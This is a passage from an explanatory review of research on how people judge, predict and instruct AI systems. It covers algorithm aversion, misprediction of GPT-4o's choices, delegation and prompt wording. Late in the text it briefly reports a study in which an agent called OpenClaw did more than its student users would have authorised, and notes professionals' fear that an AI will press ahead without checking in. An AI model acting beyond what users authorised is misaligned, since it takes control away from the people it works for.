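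Responses vary a lot around this average. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded worst to AI with a body, such as robots, and better to AI assistants or plain algorithms. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. They have also become less negative over time, with aversion close to zero in the most recent years. The effects were smaller in more realistic studies, so some of the aversion may come from how researchers set up their experiments. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) also found a small, shrinking reluctance to accept AI, based on 287 results covering more than 119,000 people. People may be getting used to AI, or AI may be getting better, and we can't separate these explanations using the trend alone.

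In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why people prefer AI for some tasks and humans for others. They looked at whether people think AI is more capable than humans at the task and whether they think the task calls for personal treatment. Their meta-analysis covers 442 results from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27), and they preferred humans in all other cases (d = −0.50). At these effect sizes, a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favorable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

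MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or judging which period a painting comes from. They are reluctant to use it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, even though it can match or beat humans at both, because they think these tasks need a personal approach. People can also disagree about whether a task needs one. A recruiter may see sorting CVs as impersonal work that suits a machine, while applicants feel that their own CV deserves a human reader.

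The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports the four possible combinations separately. The figures below leave out eight outliers, and the last column applies the formula above.

| AI seems more capable | Personal treatment seems necessary | d | AI rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | 58% |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | 38% |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | 40% |
| No | No | −0.47 | 37% |

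So believing that AI is better at a task is not enough to make people prefer it. The evidence for this is thinner than the rest, with only 27 results in the second row. Even in the first row, the preference for AI is far from universal. Qin and colleagues estimate that 80% of comparable studies would find a d between −0.14 and 0.67, a range that includes a mild preference for humans.

Separate coders rated the tasks, so the analysis depends on them seeing the tasks much as the original participants did. The two questions do seem to capture something specific. When the researchers replaced one or both of them with ratings of how analytical or emotional a task was, the new combinations did not significantly predict where people would prefer AI. The age of the articles is a more serious limitation. They date from 2000 to 2022, so they describe reactions to robots, formulas and early voice assistants.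 Some of these reactions may have faded, given the trend that Zehnle and colleagues found.

The two meta-analyses seem to conflict on robots. Qin and colleagues report that appreciation is stronger for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded worst to robots. Both could be right if people like robots for the few jobs they think robots do best and dislike them for other jobs, but neither result establishes this.

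### The fear of being treated as an average case

The importance people place on personal treatment suggests they think an algorithm applies the same rule to everybody and ignores what makes each person different.

The clearest evidence comes from medicine. In 2019 Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge published a series of experiments in which people were less willing to accept care from an AI than from a comparable human. NYU's *Patients trust doctors over medical AI* (2019) gives their main explanation, which is that patients worry an AI is worse than a human at accounting for their particular characteristics and circumstances. The researchers call this "uniqueness neglect".

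The researchers tested this explanation by removing the cause of the worry. According to Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, participants were no longer reluctant to use an AI if it tailored care to their condition or if a human oversaw its decisions. The reluctance also disappeared when they were considering care for somebody else. This last result suggests that people object to an algorithm treating patients as average only when they are the patient. It may also help explain why Logg's participants welcomed an algorithm's advice about romance, since they were predicting Julia's or Mike's tastes rather than choosing their own dates.

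Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed three of the experiments on this resistance. Participants had compared two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the second provider. When the second provider was an AI with a better record than the human, average scores ranged from 4.6 to 6.0, so people preferred the AI when they knew it was better. Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never said otherwise. They had claimed that people prefer a human when all else is equal, and that people give an AI less credit for a better record than they would give a human. The data support both points, and Pezzo and Beckstead accept that a superior human was more popular than an equally superior AI.

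The same belief appears in the 2015 forecasting experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the model with the human forecaster on several qualities, including how well each treated every case individually. Participants thought the human was better at this when the cases were business students, but saw little difference or slightly favoured the model when the cases were US states. People seem to think a formula will miss something about an individual person that it wouldn't miss about a state.

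Other beliefs may also play a part. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found that people resist medical AI partly because it seems to be a black box, while they overestimate how well they understand a human doctor's decisions.

The theory predicts the behavior of some systems better than others. The admissions model based its forecast on a fixed set of facts about each student, so anyone who feared that it would overlook an unusual life story was right. An assistant built on a large language model can take account of almost anything a user tells it. But if the user tells it nothing, it has to rely on its defaults, which may well suit an average person better than that user.

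### Accepting an answer and asking for one

Hardly any of this research measures what people ask for. Participants choose between two forecasters, adjust an estimate towards advice they are given, or say whether they would use a service. The researchers set the task and define a good result in advance, so participants don't have to write a request.

A study of whether people accept an algorithm's advice can't show what they would ask it for, because the same belief can lead to different requests. Suppose a woman believes that AI treats everyone as an average case, but uses an assistant to plan her meals anyway. She might describe her allergies, her budget and her dislike of aubergine in detail, because she expects the assistant to ignore whatever she doesn't insist on. Or she might leave out the details and type "healthy dinner ideas", because she expects the assistant to ignore them however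 she asks.

Acceptance experiments also reveal little about what people think a system is for. People have no obvious reason to suspect a forecasting model of flattering them or serving a company's interests. Li, Lai and Wang argue that people judge AI differently depending on whether they see it as a tool or as an agent that makes its own decisions. They cite research by Vanneste and Puranam in which people who saw an AI as an agent were more averse to being betrayed by it and held it to a higher standard of trust. If so, results from the older experiments may be a poor guide to how people treat assistants that book, buy and send things for them.

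### What people will hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person saw nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. Respondents said how much of each task they would want an AI to do, assuming it could do all of it. That assumption set aside some of the doubts about capability that matter so much in the meta-analyses.

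People were much more willing to hand some tasks to an AI than others. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) scored highest. Mental health and emotional support scored lowest (1.51), and 32% of people wanted the AI to do none of it. Physical health, creative work and professional tasks also scored below 2. Across all the tasks, people gave the AI the whole job in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%.

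Respondents who trusted the AI more with a task wanted it to do more, and this was one of the strongest associations in the study. People also wanted to delegate more if they had already used AI for that task or expected to save money, and less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy had no detectable association with delegation once the researchers accounted for the other factors. These findings don't establish what causes what. Trust may lead people to delegate, or people who like the idea of delegating may report more trust. People may also delegate too much if they wrongly expect the AI to choose as they would.

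The survey's one question about motives asked how far the agent might serve its provider's business goals instead of the user's needs. Many Reddit users had the same suspicion about ChatGPT's flattery. But Wheeler and colleagues don't list this question among the predictors in their main analysis, so the analysis doesn't show whether people with this suspicion delegate less.

The respondents are not typical of the public. About 62% had a positive attitude to AI, and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. Workers may be more cautious. Wheeler and colleagues describe a study by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human control than experts thought necessary.

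The new survey also asked people who wanted any help from an AI to describe how it should do the task. Most research on acceptance doesn't ask this, and the answers are closer to requests. Of the 2,156 answers the researchers could classify, about two-thirds were requests for the AI to help, suggest or work alongside the person, almost half were requests for it to do the job itself, and a quarter included both. One respondent wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming".

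Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps the final say. But only 9% of respondents explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule what the AI did, and only 16% asked it to adapt to their preferences, history or circumstances. Many of the others may have taken both for granted, or seen no need to mention them in a survey about an imaginary agent.

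## Do people expect an AI to choose as they would?

Someone who hands a decision to an AI without describing their preferences may trust it to choose well, but for many decisions that means suiting their particular tastes, and people can misjudge how closely an AI's choices will match their own. Anthropomorphic projection means expecting an AI's choices to be closer to the average human's than they are. Self-projection means expecting an AI's choices to resemble one's own. The traveller who trusted his assistant not to send him through Warsaw overnight may have done either. If most people would refuse that route and the assistant would book it, he was projecting anthropomorphically. If he hates night travel far more than most people do and expected the assistant to avoid it just as firmly, he was self-projecting.

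*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) looked for both mistakes by paying people to predict what an AI would choose.

### Predicting GPT-4o's choices

In January 2025 the researchers recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each person made nine choices that could earn them tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. In four of them, participants decided how many tokens to give to a randomly chosen participant, and in two, how many to bet on a risky investment. In another, they said how many tokens in 60 days would be as good as 150 tokens in 30 days. They also played a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting. Finally, they guessed a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to two-thirds of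 the average guess.

Most of these tasks have no right answer. How much to give away depends on how generous you are, and how much to bet depends on how you feel about risk.

Participants then learned that a chatbot had answered the same questions on behalf of a user, and they read its instructions. These explained that the user was busy, wanted an answer in an exact format and might earn tokens from it, but did not describe the user's tastes. Participants predicted the chatbot's average answer to each question, and to one new question about giving. They earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of the true average. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though the researchers did not tell participants this. The researchers had registered both hypotheses before collecting any data, in the plan *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025).

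To measure anthropomorphic projection, He and colleagues calculated a relative prediction accuracy for each task:

relative prediction accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

Here P is the average prediction, Y is the AI's average choice and X is the participants' own average choice. A score of 1 means that the average prediction matched the AI's average choice, and 0 means that it matched the participants' own. A score of 0.5 means that it was halfway between them.

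When participants had 100 tokens to share, they gave away 27.27 on average and predicted that the AI would give away 31.68. It gave away 48.94. Their prediction was 17.26 tokens from the AI's choice and only 4.41 from the human one, so the score is

1 − 17.26 / (17.26 + 4.41) ≈ 0.20

This was the highest score of the nine, and the lowest was 0.08.

| Task | People's choice | Prediction for AI | GPT-4o's choice | Relative prediction accuracy | Self-projection |
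|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens (35% chance to triple the bet) | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Bet from 200 tokens (50% chance of 2.5 times the bet) | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Give from 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Give from 300 tokens | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
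| Give from 100 tokens, gift doubled | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Give from 100 tokens, gift halved | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

People did expect the AI to differ from humans a little, and in eight of the nine tasks they got the direction right. The exception was the bet with a 35% chance of winning, where they expected the AI to bet slightly more than they had, but it bet little more than a third as much. This task still scores 0.15 because the formula measures only distances, although people would have predicted better by assuming that the AI would bet the same as the average human.

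About 11% of participants copied text from the page at least once, and some of them may have asked a chatbot for help. Without that 11%, the scores were even lower.

GPT-4o's choices don't fit any obvious character. It gave away more than people did and was more patient, but it cooperated only 10% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. A participant would have wrongly predicted its choices in the prisoner's dilemma by picturing a kinder human, or how much it gave away by picturing a more calculating one.

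Participants would have done better on the simplest giving tasks if they had predicted the choice people think is right. The usual social norm is an equal split, which is almost exactly what GPT-4o chose. People also seem to apply much the same norm to machines. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people, in representative samples from the UK and the US, to judge decisions about splitting money. Some judged a person's decisions, and others judged those of a language model acting for a person. In the experiment on simple gifts, people rated the model's offers as less appropriate than the same offers from a human, but the most common judgement was the same for both. The study measured what people think an AI should do, which may differ from what they expect it to do.

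### Predictions that follow the predictor

GPT-4o gave the same average answer whoever was predicting it. If participants had set aside their own tastes, generous and selfish people would have made the same predictions on average. To test this, He and colleagues fitted a straight line to the data from each task, with a person's own choice on one axis and their prediction on the other. The slope is how much the prediction rises for each extra token in the person's own choice.

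The slopes ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, and all were statistically significant. For gifts from 100 tokens, the slope was 0.35. Someone who gave nothing would typically predict that the AI would give about 22 tokens, and someone who gave half would predict about 40. In the prisoner's dilemma, people who cooperated put the AI's chance of cooperating about 15 percentage points higher than people who defected did.

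These slopes are probably too low, because a single choice is a noisy measure of a person's tastes. When the researchers used choices in related tasks to correct for this, the slopes for bets and gifts rose to between 0.41 and 0.55.

Participants had just made their own choices, so they may have reused a number they remembered. The new question, about giving from 200 tokens, checked for this. People who had been generous in the other giving tasks also predicted a more generous AI. Their choices in any one of those tasks explained between 11% and 18% of the variation in predictions, while their bets explained less than 4%. He and colleagues conclude that people project a trait, such as generosity, and not just a particular answer. The check doesn't fully rule out reuse, since someone who remembered giving 30 tokens out of 100 could have doubled it.

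People also project their own choices onto each other. In September 2025, another 300 participants made the nine choices and then predicted what other participants had chosen. The slopes were similar, averaging 0.87 times as large for the AI as for people. But the average predictions were much more accurate for people. Participants gave away 20 tokens out of 100 and predicted that others would give away 24, an error of 4 tokens, compared with 17 for the AI. The comparison is rough because the two samples differed in age and other respects. Still, it suggests that self-projection is an ordinary habit that people carry over to AI, and that their difficulty with AI lies more in knowing what it typically does.

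Self-projection can be reasonable. Someone who knows little about how other people behave can treat herself as a sample of one, and if she thinks an AI imitates people, her own choice is some evidence about what it will choose. But participants with different tastes disagreed about an AI that had given a single average answer, so many of them had to be wrong.

People may expect an AI to resemble them and still fear that a medical AI will treat them as an average case, a fear called uniqueness neglect. Patients may be thinking about their particular circumstances and doubt that the AI will take them into account, whereas someone guessing how many tokens an AI will give away may start from what seems reasonable to them. That guess doesn't require believing that the AI knows anything about them. Slopes well below 1 also mean that people expected only a partial resemblance.

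Experience with AI did not seem to help people predict its choices. Those who used generative AI at least two days a week projected their own preferences onto AI about as much as those who used it less, and their predictions were no more accurate. Paying subscribers did no better. People who had used a text chatbot such as ChatGPT projected slightly more than those who hadn't. Everyday use may teach people little about an AI's preferences because they rarely see what it would have chosen for somebody else. He and colleagues compared different people at a single point in time, so their study can't show how one person's predictions change with practice.

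### When misjudging an AI leads to delegating too much

He and colleagues combined both mistakes in a single equation. Suppose a user would choose a, the average person would choose m, and the AI will choose m + b, where b is the AI's bias. The user expects the AI to choose

ρ·a + (1 − ρ)·m + r·b

The parameter ρ (rho) measures self-projection. When ρ is 0, the user ignores her own tastes when predicting the AI, and when it is 1, she expects the AI to act as if everyone shared her tastes. The parameter r is the share of the AI's bias that she anticipates, so a low r means strong anthropomorphic projection. The experiment estimates ρ from the slopes and r from relative prediction accuracy.

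The equation can also be read as a weighted average, with a weight of ρ on the user's own choice, r on the AI's actual choice and the rest on the average person's choice. For gifts from 100 tokens, the weights were roughly 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45. In the experiment, ρ and r added up to between 0.28 and 0.60, whereas they would add up to 1 if people mixed only their own choice with the AI's actual one.

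To see how much harm these mistakes might do, imagine that a charity asks a woman for a donation. How much she should give depends on how effective the charity is and how generous she is. She knows how much more or less generous she is than the average person, a difference called θ (theta), but learning about the charity takes effort. She can choose an amount based on her generosity alone, research the charity herself, or let an AI decide. The AI has accurate information about how effective the charity is, but it gives the amount that would suit the average person, plus any bias. Her loss is the square of the error in the amount given.

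If the AI's bias averages zero across decisions, she delegates when

r²·E[b²] + (1 − ρ)²·θ² < min{σ², c + v}

The left side is the loss she expects from delegating, where E[b²] is the average squared bias. On the right, σ² is the spread (variance) of charities' effectiveness, which is also her average loss if she decides without research. The effort she puts into research is c, and v is the loss from any uncertainty that remains after it. The true loss from delegating is E[b²] + θ². Because ρ and r lie between 0 and 1, either kind of projection can only make delegating look better than it is.

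Suppose that the AI has no bias, the spread of charities is 1, and the woman's own type, θ, is 1.5. Suppose also that her self-projection is 0.4, close to the middle of the experimental estimates, and that research costs her 2 but removes all uncertainty.

expected loss from delegating = (1 − 0.4)² × 1.5² = 0.81

true loss from delegating = 1.5² = 2.25

Acting alone without research would cost her 1. She expects to lose only 0.81 by delegating, so she accepts and loses 2.25.

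Somebody with more unusual tastes can lose less than she does. A man whose type is 1.8 expects to lose 1.17 by delegating, so he decides for himself and loses only 1. In this example, anyone whose type is between 1 and about 1.67 delegates by mistake, while people with higher types realize that the AI won't suit them.

A better aligned AI can also leave the woman worse off. An earlier version might have been biased by 3, upwards as often as downwards, and she might have anticipated a fifth of this bias (r = 0.2). She would then have expected a loss of 0.04 × 9 = 0.36 from the bias on top of the 0.81, or 1.17 in total, so she would have acted alone and lost 1. If the developer then removes the bias, the AI makes the ideal choice for the average person every time. The woman starts delegating, and her loss rises to 2.25 because the AI hasn't improved enough to justify how much more she relies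 on it.

He and his colleagues prove a version of this for users who all have the same tastes, where anthropomorphic projection alone is enough to cause the harm. The harm can't happen to someone who predicts the AI correctly or follows a fixed rule about when to delegate.

The model predicts that people will delegate too much, but the experiment did not test this, because participants could not delegate choices to the AI. The woman in the example also cannot tell the AI that she is unusually generous. She could tell a real assistant, if she thought of it and could describe it, but *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found that people communicate their preferences better through choices than through written prompts.

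### Which AI, and how it answers

GPT-4o had no chance to reason before choosing in the experiment. He and colleagues told it to reply with only a number or a letter, recorded the probabilities of its 20 most likely first tokens and averaged them. An assistant that works through a problem first might choose differently, especially in the guessing game, where the best number depends on what everyone else will guess.

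One-token choices can also depend on how a question presents the options. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments by answering with a single token. Every model was averse to risk, though how averse varied by developer. The models usually ranked the investments consistently, but moving an option within the list, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one option to another. When a model is nearly indifferent between two options, such details can change its choice, so even a well-informed user would find the choice hard to predict.

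The size of anthropomorphic projection depends heavily on which AI people are predicting. He and colleagues asked three other models of the time the same questions. From 100 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave away 89, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave away none, and GPT-4o-mini gave away 31. Participants' average prediction, 31.68, was far off for both Gemini models but almost perfect for GPT-4o-mini, with a relative prediction accuracy of 0.94. Across the three models, 5 of the 27 accuracy scores were above 0.5. Participants did not know which chatbot they were predicting, so some of their error may reflect reasonable uncertainty about that.

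OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much more capable models, and nobody appears to have repeated the prediction experiment with one of them. Newer models don't all share GPT-4o's generosity, so someone who learned from GPT-4o that AI is generous could be badly wrong about some of them. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models all gave away more than people did in a simple giving task. But when players chose how much to pay into a common fund, DeepSeek contributed more than people and Qwen contributed less. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar game in which the Muse and Qwen models earned a lot for themselves and left their partners with little, and it estimates that both had almost no altruism. It also reports that every model tested earned more for itself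 in games than the preferences inferred from its answers to questions would predict.

He and colleagues expect self-projection to last longer than the particular mistakes they found people making about GPT-4o. As long as people with different tastes are trying to predict the same answer from an AI, each person's prediction can lean towards what they would choose themselves, however good the AI's answer is.

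Personalisation complicates this, because an assistant with notes from past conversations may choose differently for different people, whereas GPT-4o knew nothing about the user. If an assistant learns that a user is cautious with money and invests accordingly, the user is right to expect caution. As He and colleagues point out, their model still applies to whatever the assistant hasn't learned. The assistant's notes might show that the user is cautious but not that she has just inherited a house and feels like taking a risk.

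*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compares real choices by 1,000 Facebook users with those made for them by generic and personalised AI agents, and reports that using such agents makes people's choices less distinctive and less varied. This would be a problem mainly for people with unusual tastes, as in the charity example.

### Expecting human strengths and weaknesses

People also use what they know about humans to judge what an AI can do. Questions about ability, unlike questions of taste, usually have a right answer, so researchers can check whether the AI succeeds where people expect it to.

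In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They use the term "human generalization function" for how people generalise from the answer they see to what they believe about the other question. They collected 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task, from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

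For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. The changes that did occur were fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model trained on these examples, identified the pairs that would change people's expectations with a score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It predicted that people would change their expectations after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones.

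A model's abilities may not go together the way a person's do. After seeing Llama-2 solve an economics problem, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical question. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had already found that people expect an AI's abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't.

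A more capable model can therefore be less useful in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But someone who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it can't do, while someone using the first model may sensibly use it only for arithmetic.

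To look for this effect in real models, the researchers used BERT's predictions to estimate what people would believe about eight of them, then scored how well those beliefs matched the models' answers, from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.57, for users who would rely on a model if they thought it more than 50% likely to be right. It scored lowest for users who needed to be 99% sure, for whom a wrong answer counted far more than a missed opportunity. But the gap there was small, with GPT-4 at 0.379 and the best model at 0.392, and all eight models are now old.

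Vafa and colleagues also compared how well people judge humans and AI, but used only 585 pairs of questions from two kinds of task. Participants' confidence matched humans' performance better than language models' performance. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), Rambachan suggests that people may get better at judging language models by using them more. He and colleagues found no sign of this improvement for preferences, but ability may be easier to learn about because users can often find out whether an answer was right.

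Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, examined the assumption that problems people find hard are also hard for AI. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly and did no better on the questions people found easy than on the ones they found hard.

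Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that people find harder. The 911 people predicting its performance lowered its chance of success by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in human difficulty. They put its chances at around 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. They also judged its ability from its answers, as a teacher might judge a pupil's. A success raised their opinion of it more when the problem was hard, and a failure lowered their opinion more when the problem was easy.

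This can lead people to use an AI for everything or nothing. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux used easy problems, of which humans solved 78%, and hard ones, of which humans solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of each, so the best strategy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. After 60 rounds of practice, 34% of participants still chose the AI for both when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. When the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box", only 15% did, and the share who chose the best strategy rose from 55% to 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

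Dreyfuss and Raux found a related effect among people who might really use a chatbot. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents mistakes by Dewey, a parenting chatbot. The mistakes were all equally useless, but some were easier to understand. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is no help, but a person might make the same mistake. Recommending baby food is much stranger. Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lost more trust in Dewey, and 39% of them chose a link to it over parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so parents who turned it down because of a strange mistake may have given up a good source of advice.

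## Do beliefs about the AI decide how much people spell out?

People have little reason to describe their tastes to an AI they expect to choose as they would. If beliefs shape requests, then, people should write less when they trust an AI's judgement and more when they expect it to take them literally. Two studies published in 2026 found that professionals who use AI heavily wrote twice as much for an AI as for a human colleague, while at about the same time ChatGPT users were increasingly leaving out even what they wanted it to do.

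### One project, two briefs

Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, Google DeepMind, to imagine managing a team that was about to gain a new member. Each participant chose a project that would take a few months, such as building a gesture-controlled musical instrument or planning a major home renovation. They then had 20 minutes to write a brief for a human colleague and 20 minutes to write one for an AI, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers described the AI as "competent" and said it could search the internet, run code and write documents.

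Briefs for an AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for a colleague. A colleague typically got a goal, the reasons it mattered and some open questions, while an AI got steps to follow, sources to read and formats to produce. Petridis and colleagues compare the colleague's brief to a compass and the AI's to railway tracks, and they attribute the difference to four beliefs about AI.

| | Belief about the AI | What participants put in its brief | One participant's words |
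|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | It follows the letter of an instruction and misses the point | Step-by-step instructions and criteria for success | "technically functional but practically unnecessary solution" |
| Drive | It keeps going unless something stops it | Compulsory pauses and progress reports | "just steamroll right ahead" |
| Knowledge | It knows a great deal but may misapply it | Approved sources and background material | "curate a specific set of background materials" |
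| Capacity | It can read and do almost any amount at little cost | Masses of files, or several AIs competing on the same job | "these agents are free and their time is free" |

Participants worried about the AI's judgement in small technical choices as well as large ones. One engineer thought an AI told to "use a database" might pick a sophisticated one that would be very hard to maintain. He expected a colleague to see, without being told, that the project needed something simpler. Participants guarded against this by breaking goals into steps and describing the result they wanted. One asked the AI to score the novelty of his research from 0 to 100 and explain its reasoning.

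Half the participants told the AI which sources to use. The man planning the renovation listed San Francisco's building and planning departments, the history of the neighbourhood and social media posts by people with first-hand experience. If he had been briefing a human, he would have kept just the first two paragraphs of the brief, because he would only hire somebody who already knew where to look.

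The belief about capacity makes the word counts harder to interpret. Participants shortened the colleague's brief because they thought human attention was valuable and that sending someone thousands of files would be rude. They didn't have these concerns about an AI. Someone who fully trusts an AI's judgement might therefore still write it the longer brief, because reading takes it so little effort. Petridis and colleagues point out that employees of a large technology company rarely see the bill for computing, so people who pay for their own AI may use it more sparingly.

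### Telling an AI when to stop

Participants who worried that the AI would press ahead blamed its training to follow instructions rather than disobedience. They thought this training made it always attempt an answer, even if the instructions were ambiguous or were based on a mistake. One expected it to choose a single direction and "go all in on it", which on a long project could waste a lot of work before anybody noticed.

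Seven of the 16 participants wrote rules for when the AI had to check in. A designer exploring a new product demanded a daily report on what the AI had learned, where it was stuck, what it would do next and whether it had changed its mind about anything. If it was uncertain, it had to ask him straight away. A researcher planning a literature review told the AI to wait for her approval of the search criteria before it started searching. By contrast, one participant briefing a colleague just proposed a chat at the next meeting in two weeks. After setting his reporting rules, the designer had to tell the AI that it was otherwise free to explore as widely as it liked, a freedom participants gave colleagues without mentioning it.

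Four participants wanted check-ins to slow the AI down so that they could keep up with it, a reason that had less to do with the AI's judgement.

The fear that an AI will go ahead without asking has some basis. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 university students used an AI agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, such as emailing a professor and planning a schedule. They were dissatisfied because the agent did more than they would have authorised, not because it made errors. People outside the technology industry ask for similar limits. One respondent to the delegation survey by Wheeler and colleagues was happy for an AI to act by itself but wanted to "approve and review major changes". Whether people want the AI to pause depends on the task, though. In 77% of the survey's answers about scheduling appointments and 70% of those about translation, respondents asked the AI to do the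 job itself.

Nobody gave any of the briefs to an AI or a colleague to carry out, so the study can't show whether the extra detail improved the work, made it worse or made no difference. Nor can it show whether the AI would really have rushed ahead without that detail. Asking people to write two versions of the same brief may also have encouraged them to make the versions different. Petridis and colleagues expect some of the detail to become unnecessary as AI gets better at working out what people mean.

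### From "translate this to English" to "to English"

ChatGPT users seem to have started spelling out less in their requests, judging by chats they chose to share publicly. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, focusing on those that asked ChatGPT to carry out a task rather than only give information. A word such as "translate" or "summarise" named the action in 62.9% of the 661 task requests from 2023, but in only 48.0% of the 675 from 2025.

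Šekrst and Karlić illustrate the change with a translation request. A user who would have typed "translate this to English" in 2023 could type "to English" in 2025 and leave ChatGPT to infer the verb. Other people paste in an essay or a block of code without instructions. Fragments and pasted text of this kind together made up 8% of requests in 2023 and 17% in 2025, while full commands fell from 34% to 28%. Questions that asked for information stayed at about a third. They are harder to shorten, because cutting "how do you say this in French" to "in French" turns it into a translation request.

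Many of these prompts came in the middle of a conversation, where "do the same for the rest" is clear. But people also named the action less often in their opening prompts, where the share fell from 67.6% to 55.4%. With 296 opening requests in one year and 251 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for that drop is about 4 to 20 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Longer conversations also explain little of the overall fall. If opening prompts had made up the same share of requests in 2025 as in 2023, 48.9% of requests in 2025 would have named the action, less than a point more than actually did.

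Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users once expected ChatGPT to follow instructions literally and now trust it to understand hints, which would mean the literal servant theory lost ground in two years. But they counted only how many prompts named the action, which is one of several things a person can spell out. Someone who types "to English, formal, for my landlord, keep it under 100 words" has left out the verb and specified nearly everything else. The professionals who wrote to an AI at length were mostly adding details like these, so the two studies conflict less than their word counts and percentages make it seem.

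### Why the professionals wrote more

Progress in AI can't explain the difference between the two groups. The professionals wrote their briefs with models such as GPT-5 in mind, and the shared chats run up to October 2025, when GPT-5 was already out.

The length of the task probably matters a great deal. If ChatGPT misreads "to English", the user finds out within seconds and can type something else. Users can't catch a mistake that quickly when an AI works alone for days. One participant compared briefing it to steering a Mars rover, where each command takes 18 minutes to arrive and the driver has plenty of time to wonder whether he "pushed the wrong button". People may spell more out whenever correcting a mistake is slow, whatever they think of the AI's judgement. However, each professional wrote both briefs about the same project, so the length of the task alone can't explain why they wrote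 more for the AI than for the colleague.

How much is at stake seems to matter less. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used an automated tool to rate 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude in April and May 2026. The most common rating for the precision of a user's wording was 2, on a scale where 1 meant a vague, high-level goal. Wording was only 21% more precise on high-stakes tasks than on trivial ones (roughly half a point), while conversations about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long (12.4 turns against 6.5). A rating and a count of turns aren't directly comparable, but people seem to handle important work mainly by going back and forth with the AI, with a modest increase in precision.

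These figures compare different people doing different jobs, so something other than the stakes could explain the differences. For instance, a contract needs more precise language than a poem. The researchers checked the AI's instructions for each rating on just ten conversations, revising the instructions until its ratings matched their own. The data also exclude Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's products for longer independent work, where users might write the most detailed instructions.

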